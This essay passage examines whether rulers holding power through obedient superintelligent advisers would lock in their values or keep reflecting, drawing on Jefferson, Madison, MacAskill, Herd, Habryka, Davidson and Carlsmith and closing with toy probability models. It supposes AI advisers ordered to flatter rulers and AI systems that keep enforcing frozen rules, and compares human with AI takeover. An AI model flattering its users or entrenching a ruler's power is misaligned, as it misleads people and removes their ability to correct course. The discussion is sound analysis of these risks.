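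Whole constitutions do not usually last long either. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that a new national constitution has an expected lifespan of about nineteen years, and found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend. A founder who wants a constitution to survive therefore has some reason to allow amendments, including ones she would dislike.

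These figures measure how long constitutions lasted, but a country's values can outlast its constitution or change while it remains in force. France has replaced its constitution many times since 1789 without permanently abandoning the Declaration of the Rights of Man. The United States has kept its constitution since 1789, but few Americans now share the framers' views on slavery or on who should vote. No AI system enforced any of these constitutions, so their short lifespans are weak evidence of how long a clause could last if one did.

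### Jefferson and Madison on binding the future

Thomas Jefferson recommended nineteen years as the maximum life of a constitution. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the world but has no right to control it after death. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years. After that, he thought, a law that had not been renewed rested on force and not on right.

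He anticipated the objection that people can repeal a law they dislike. He answered that repeal takes an organised majority, and that factions, bribery and unequal representation can obstruct it. So, as with the council of seven, it matters whether a rule continues or lapses when nobody acts.

Madison replied in February 1790. He feared that a constitution with an expiry date would never gain the respect that comes with age, and that the country might have no government if people could not agree on a new constitution in time. Property would lose value as the date approached, because nobody would know which rights would survive. He also thought that the dead could fairly leave obligations to the living. For example, a generation that borrows to win independence may ask its descendants, who enjoy the benefits, to help repay the debt. Madison thought that people who are free to repeal a law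 but do not can be taken to have agreed to it.

His argument is strongest when repeal is a real possibility. If the ruler's AI systems will block any law that lets people leave the faith, nobody can infer from her subjects' silence whether they agree. Jefferson's rule, by contrast, would end a tyrant's reign, but it would end a minority's protections just as readily, and a temporary majority might choose not to renew those protections.

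In 1825, Jefferson worried that a law professor at the new University of Virginia might teach political doctrines that Jefferson considered heresies, so he helped prescribe the texts on government. Madison doubted that texts would be enough and preferred to rely on choosing the right professor. Jefferson could sincerely think that the dead have no right to bind the living and still try to influence what the living would believe.

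### Current rules on the values of AI systems

Governments have begun to regulate the values that AI systems express. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that calls for the overthrow of the socialist system. A 2024 technical document from a Chinese standards committee made the requirement more concrete: a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should.

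In July 2025, US President Trump signed an order barring developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into the answers of language models they sell to federal agencies. The order's main example is ideas associated with diversity programmes. The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order that December. It does not cover models that companies sell to the public, and a later president can revoke it.

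Neither rule clearly shows leaders protecting their own values from change. The Chinese measures exempt systems that an organisation develops and uses without offering them to the public, so they do not show whether China's leaders would let an adviser of their own question socialism in private. Censoring public chatbots is also as useful to a government that fears protest as to one that fears a loss of faith. The American order may reflect a sincere wish for neutral tools, a wish to promote the president's own views or an attempt to please his voters.

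The instructions rulers give their private advisers would be more telling evidence. Suppose a government forbids public models to criticise its founding doctrine but orders a secret one to make the strongest case against it every month. That would suggest the government fears its subjects' conclusions more than its own. Such instructions would probably be secret, a problem historians already have with earlier rulers.

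### Which rulers leave a record

Historians know most about the rulers who announced what they were protecting, because a leader who writes an unalterable clause leaves a document, while one who changes her mind in conversation may leave no record. In a hypothetical group of 100 rulers, 20 guard their values. If historians find clear evidence of motive for half of those 20 but for only one in twenty of the other 80, their list will contain ten rulers who guarded their values and four who did not. Rulers who guarded their values would then make up 71% of the list but only 20% of the whole group.

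Successful entrenchment also attracts more attention than failure. People remember Solon partly because later Athenians admired his laws, and many other lawgivers must have sworn their cities to rules that nobody wrote down. Rulers' public statements are biased too. A ruler whose subjects obey her as a guardian of the faith has good reason to say she fears losing her faith, whatever she thinks in private. Officials may also edit her speeches before anyone else reads them.

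The bias can be reversed for rulers who allowed debate. Gorbachev is famous because his reforms ended in the collapse of the Soviet Union. A king who regularly listened to a heretic for thirty years and kept his faith would be a better example of open reflection, but a chronicler would have had little reason to mention it.

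## Forecasts of what rulers with AI advisers would do

Several writers on the long-term future have tried to predict what rulers would do if they could ask a superhuman adviser whether a founding commitment was a mistake, and could expect to govern for centuries. The historical rulers discussed above could do neither. The writers reason from motives, psychology and a few historical parallels, and most admit that they are guessing.

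### Why a ruler might entrench her values

In Forethought's essay on persistence, MacAskill says it is fairly likely that some people will try to control the long-term future once they can. One reason is that power helps with almost any goal, so a ruler who has secured her position for ten years has much the same reason to secure it for another ten.

MacAskill adds that leaving values open might seem morally reckless. A democrat may not want to risk a fascist government taking over, and a fascist may feel the same about communism or liberal democracy. Either could see entrenching their values as a duty, even if they don't enjoy holding power.

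He expects rapid progress in AI to strengthen these motives. New weapons or unusually persuasive ideologies could upset the balance of power, so governments would have good reason to build surveillance systems, perhaps intending them to be temporary. If medicine also ended ageing, a ruler could enjoy the benefits of office for far longer, and self-interest alone might lead her to preserve the existing order. Her AI advisers would tell her that she could pursue her aims for as long as she liked, and would explain how.

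Some people might also fix their values to impress others. MacAskill imagines a political extremist who makes his preference for his party irrevocable to show his loyalty. MacAskill thinks ordinary communities might also press their members to make themselves permanently abhor certain views. On the council of seven, a member who refused to make her faith unshakeable might look like a future traitor, even if none of the others had wanted to fix theirs first.

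These arguments apply more to power than to reflection. The ruler would put down a coup because power is useful, but that gives her no reason to avoid a private talk with her adviser. The argument from recklessness is more relevant, but its examples are about other people taking over. A ruler could keep fascists out of office and still question her own views. To apply the argument to herself, she would have to see her later self as a possible usurper, as the Russian nobleman did. She might also decide that locking in her values was the reckless choice, if she thought they could contain a serious mistake.

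MacAskill doesn't treat entrenchment as certain, since even a dictator who never has to face an opposing argument might give up power or reflect. He expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by only about a third.

### The case that secure power improves people

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, is much more optimistic in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any human. Herd argues that people rarely bar themselves from changing their minds. He thinks a ruler whose power is already secure is unlikely to commit herself to a fixed path, because she would give up freedom by doing so.

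Herd suggests that "secure power probably purifies", reversing the proverb that power corrupts. He thinks history is a poor guide because no past ruler was really secure. Most monarchs risked torture and death, for themselves and their families, if they lost power. He thinks people's conduct depends heavily on how threatened they feel, and that years of competing for power make them worse. An obedient superintelligence, on his account, would remove the rivals and the danger.

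Past rulers also had bad information. Herd gives the example of a regional party chief who assured the Soviet leader Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. Herd thinks mistakes like this, and greed, caused far more suffering under dictators than cruelty did. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo for rubber. A ruler whose machines could produce anything would gain nothing by doing the same, and could make her subjects rich while giving up almost nothing.

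He expects such a ruler to keep reflecting, partly by talking with her adviser and other people. She would hear critics call her a tyrant and a buffoon, and would almost certainly ask the adviser whether they had a point. Self-deception is usually unconscious, but she would have to order a superintelligent adviser to flatter her, and she would remember giving the order. Her character would have decades or centuries to improve.

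This part of the argument fits the evidence that people underestimate how much they will change. It also somewhat fits the Philippine savings experiment, in which most clients declined an account that restricted access to their savings. But those clients had less to lose than a ruler who fears for her people's salvation.

Herd personally estimates a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome under a single ruler, and a 1–10% chance of a very bad one. He says that he is very uncertain, has spent limited time on the subject, and has found almost no close analysis by anyone else. His knowledge of Russian serfdom, one of his main historical examples, comes entirely from asking two AI models. He doesn't call concentrated power safe, but he thinks it may be less dangerous than giving many rivals AI systems that can invent new weapons. He would prefer that nobody built such systems until we understand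 them better.

Herd counts a future "locked into traditional values of some sort, but with everyone happy" as fairly good, so his 90–99% is also not the chance that a ruler would choose open reflection. If the ruler froze the rule against leaving the faith and gave every believer a palace, Herd might count that as a success.

He does think open reflection is the more likely path, and he expects it to lead most people to something like libertarian utilitarianism, meaning they would want others to be free and happy while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects. He accepts that people with strong religious commitments might be horrified by the futures he calls good.

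The ruler with the compulsory faith is one of these people. To her, Herd's forecast would be much like the simulations in which she gives up the rule. If she wanted to preserve the rule whatever reflection might show, trusting Herd more would lead her to guard it more closely.

Herd also concedes in a footnote that he expects some loose lock-in in the short term, because leaders attract flatterers, double down on bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions. He thinks this last habit will lead some of them to tell their AI to flatter them. He relies on boredom, curiosity and better advice to loosen their views later, which can work only if they do nothing irreversible in the meantime.

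### Whether a wiser Putin would be acceptable

Oliver Habryka (2026), who runs a web forum on AI and rationality, makes a similar argument about a living ruler in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. CEV is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which Habryka applies to Putin alone. Habryka imagines that Putin has everything he wants, faces no threat to his control of Russia, and can make himself wiser and learn any fact. He thinks Putin's resulting values would probably produce a good future, especially compared with an empty universe or one that an AI system had shaped to inhuman values.

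Habryka thinks much of the cruelty of dictators comes from what they must do to stay in power, such as buying off cronies and crushing rivals. Putin has friends and presumably loves some people, and Habryka doubts that he enjoys faking elections for its own sake. Habryka also thinks the struggle for high office selects mainly for competence and only slightly for wickedness. In the comments on the post, he said he was at least 90% confident in his conclusion about Putin.

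The thought experiment assumes that the reflection happens. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to the post, said he was more worried that Putin would not reflect well at all. Habryka agreed that this depends on how Putin gained such power. He thought events would go "much dumber" in most worlds where Putin gained it, and said his post was not about those worlds.

But Habryka found it hard to believe that Putin would fail to reflect if he had a capable and loyal AI adviser. He considered Putin competent and aware of the value of intelligence and information. Putin would have centuries to improve himself, and was unlikely to want to become less intelligent. Habryka thought that staying the same for so long would take deliberate effort.

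Another commenter pointed out that Putin could become more intelligent and better informed without examining his values. He might even lock them in, because those values would favor their own preservation. Bostrom lists gaining intelligence and preserving goals as separate useful means, and an agent can pursue both. A ruler could take daily lessons in physics and economics and still forbid any discussion of leaving the faith. Habryka's reply is more convincing when applied to a human than to a machine with a separate list of goals, since learning can change what a person wants.

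A person's values can also influence how their reflection goes. In the same discussion, Kaj Sotala described a person whose hatred of a man called Bob had become a compulsion. If the hater realised that a calmer version of himself would let Bob suffer less, he would arrange his reflection to preserve the hatred, because he wants Bob to suffer. Habryka saw this kind of hatred as a dysfunctional loop that few people would endorse after thinking about it, and Sotala agreed that some would be glad to lose it. However, the hater chooses the rules of his reflection while he still hates Bob.

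The discussion also considered believers who want sinners to burn in hell. Habryka expected almost everyone whose mind is intact to prefer true beliefs, so someone who wanted hell only because God wants it would presumably stop wanting it after learning that there is no God. Thane Ruthenis replied that hell might have become part of the believer's idea of a just world, in which case the believer would still want it after losing belief in God. Similarly, proof that the scripture against leaving was forged would change the ruler's mind only if she had wanted the rule because scripture demanded it.

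### Why a safe ruler might avoid reflection

Critics in the forum debates of 2026 also asked whether secure rulers would want to reflect at all. Several thought that religious believers might bind themselves never to leave their faith. A permanent commitment does take away freedom, as Herd says, but a believer who thinks that leaving the faith would damn her may see that freedom as a danger.

One critic wanted a safeguard for himself, though not for religious reasons. His later self could remove it only after persuading a copy of his present self. He did not want the safeguard to be absolute, because an ancient Roman should have been able to decide against slavery, however strange the idea seemed at first. He also worried that a cleverer but evil later self might win the argument. His position is a form of guarded reflection, and it shows that someone can reject frozen values without choosing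 open reflection.

It is hard to say how many believers would hold out against argument. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists certainty, extreme tribalism and a willingness to use any means as marks of history's most destructive ideologies, and calls fanaticism a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. David Althaus thinks fanaticism could matter even more in a rich future. People who no longer need jobs will not argue about how to create them, so more of their disagreements may be about final values, on which fanatics may refuse to change or compromise.

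Habryka thought that the work on fanaticism greatly exaggerated how rigid most believers are, and that nearly all of them soften or leave when the people around them change. A commenter replied that an ideology can keep its members if it keeps their surroundings stable. A secure ruler can do this more easily than any other believer. Her ministers, friends and neighbours will all be devout if she requires it, so she may never feel the pressure that changes other people's minds.

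Other replies disputed Herd's view that people grow when they are safe, arguing that moral progress often begins with necessity or a painful event. People with money and leisure tend to try entertainment first, and take up the hard work of self-improvement only when entertainment no longer satisfies them. A superintelligent AI could supply entertainment that always satisfies them. One critic doubted that a three-year-old with an obedient AI would grow up to be wise if he never faced a difficulty unless he asked for one.

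Safety may not end defensiveness either. Many people today have little reason to fear violence or hunger but still worry about what others think of them. Even if the ruler were in no danger, she could still avoid an inquiry that might show her law had ruined thousands of lives.

A ruler who neglects reflection because she is comfortable might still enjoy a debate if her adviser suggested one. Whether she reflects therefore depends largely on whether she lets the adviser raise subjects she hasn't asked about. Critics doubted that rulers would allow this, since rulers have usually preferred advisers who agree with them.

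A ruler who neglects to examine her values may never do so, however much time she has. Optimists sometimes reason as if she had a small chance each day of asking an AI for help with this, so that she would almost certainly ask eventually. But one critic pointed out that she might first ask the AI to take away her doubts or make her perfectly content, and after that the chance might be zero.

She might repeal the rule if she learned about the forgery before she could edit her own mind, but if she could edit her mind first, she might make her belief unshakeable before the evidence arrived. An honest adviser would presumably warn her that she could never change her mind about the faith again, but she might want that.

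An honest adviser also has many choices about what to say. It could point out whenever the ruler contradicted something she said the day before, and offer to help her resolve the conflict. It could just as truthfully tell her that she would be happier if she studied Confucius, or spent more time on her own scripture. Two rulers who began with the same values and had equally honest advisers could therefore end up with very different values. Whoever sets the adviser's habits has some control over the result, and a ruler who sets them herself will probably choose habits that suit her current values.

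### Who would seize power, and how far values diverge

Forecasts about the average person may not apply to someone who has seized power. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note, Davidson (2025) argues that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that those willing to take over the world are more likely than others to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). In an invented example where 5% of people have these traits strongly and are ten times as likely as anyone else to seize power, they make up about 34% of those who seize it.

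Davidson also gives a reason for optimism that resembles Herd's. People with these traits often behave badly to get something, and a world leader with very advanced technology has less to gain by mistreating others, so such a person might act more morally once in secure control. Overall, Davidson still leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover.

These traits affect conduct more directly than they affect the choice of a reflection procedure. A narcissist may have no doctrine to protect but find it painful to examine himself. A gentle and generous believer may freeze her values at once. A ruler who inherited her position or won an election may not have these traits.

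One commenter also objected to Habryka's view that high office selects mainly for competence, arguing that a dictator's competence consists largely of stopping rivals from organising and that this skill can't be separated from the character that goes with it. Stalin's paranoia, for example, was how he prevented coups. A ruler with that history might still be suspicious after her last rival had gone, and would then suspect an adviser who began to change the ruler's mind of conspiring against her.

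A ruler's willingness to reflect also depends on where she expects reflection to lead. AI theorists often warn that a sufficiently powerful AI system whose values differ slightly from ours could produce a terrible future. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks why this would not also apply between people. He borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likened moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then run to opposite ends of the region. Under nearly every moral system, people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But some utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while others want only to prevent suffering. Carlsmith notes that with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might leave it empty.

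Some writers hope that people would agree if they all reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Herd holds a version of it, predicting that most people would end up as libertarian utilitarians. Habryka makes a weaker claim, that most of the results would be good even if people diverged a great deal.

If values do diverge, the ruler has more reason to protect hers from her later self. Carlsmith describes an extreme version of this reasoning. Someone who trusts only values exactly like her own can't trust herself next year, since a book, a love affair or even indigestion might change her values slightly. She would want the person she is now to become dictator. Carlsmith does not hold this view, and he thinks many people would do far better with the future than an AI that turned everything into paperclips.

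The same reasoning is a problem for a ruler who freezes her values before deciding whether she prefers sincere believers or a larger number of people who pretend to believe. If she had enough power, the two answers would lead to very different countries.

### Whether lock-in or open reflection would come first

Both sides appeal to how much time a ruler would have. Herd and Habryka expect that a ruler with centuries to think would examine her values at some point, but she would also have many chances in that time to lock them in. Some hypothetical rates illustrate how these arguments interact.

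If the ruler has a 1% chance each year of irreversibly locking in her values, the chance that she does so within 300 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Now suppose that each year there is also a 2% chance of a lasting turn to open reflection, and that whichever event happens first rules out the other. If *l* is the yearly chance of lock-in and *r* is the yearly chance of the turn to open reflection, then

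chance that lock-in comes first = l / (l + r) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.02) = 1/3

The chance that the ruler ever locks in her values falls from near certainty to one in three, even though her chance of doing so in any year when neither event has happened yet is the same as before. A forecast that considers only one of the two events will therefore be badly wrong.

Nobody has measured either rate, and the rates may not be constant. MacAskill thinks the early years of advanced AI would be especially dangerous, because rapid change would give those in power strong reasons to secure their position. Rulers also differ, and averages can hide this. The table shows how much changes in the rates matter.

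| Assumption | How often lock-in comes first |
|---|---|
| Every ruler has a 1% yearly chance of lock-in and a 2% yearly chance of turning to open reflection | 33% |
| The same, except that in the first ten years the chances are 5% for lock-in and 1% for open reflection | 56% |
| Half of rulers have a 2% chance of lock-in and never turn to open reflection; the other half have a 4% chance of turning to it and never lock in | 50% |

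The last row has the same average rates as the first, but the result depends on which type of person gains power. Habit could also matter. If both chances in the first row halved every ten years as the ruler settled into a routine, there would be about a 55% chance that she never did either, leaving her values unexamined but not locked in.

The most important dispute is over whether open reflection or frozen values would be permanent. A ruler who reflects openly can stop whenever she likes. If she has a 0.1% chance each year of freezing her values, the chance that she freezes them within a thousand years is 63%. If freezing is permanent, every such ruler who lives long enough will end up with frozen values.

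But rulers who freeze their values may still change them later. Herd doubts that people can hold a grudge for centuries, and thinks most strange preferences would eventually give way to boredom or curiosity. Even MacAskill's central cases of lock-in include rulers who could change their minds but never do, and whether such rulers would really never do so is a psychological question. If a ruler has a 0.5% chance each year of reconsidering her frozen values, she has a 78% chance of doing so within 300 years.

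If rulers' values can both freeze and thaw, the long-run share of rulers with frozen values depends on the rates of these two changes. With a 0.1% yearly chance of freezing and a 0.5% yearly chance of thawing, about 17% of rulers would have frozen values at any time in the distant future. If the two rates were swapped, the share would be about 83%. The original chances of 1% and 2% would no longer matter.

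AI could make it much harder for a ruler to abandon values she had frozen, because loyal systems could keep enforcing a rule after she had turned against it. She could try to protect open reflection in the same way, by ordering her AI systems to refuse any later command to end the debate. But she would then be unable to revise that commitment or stop the debate, even if she came to believe it was doing serious harm.
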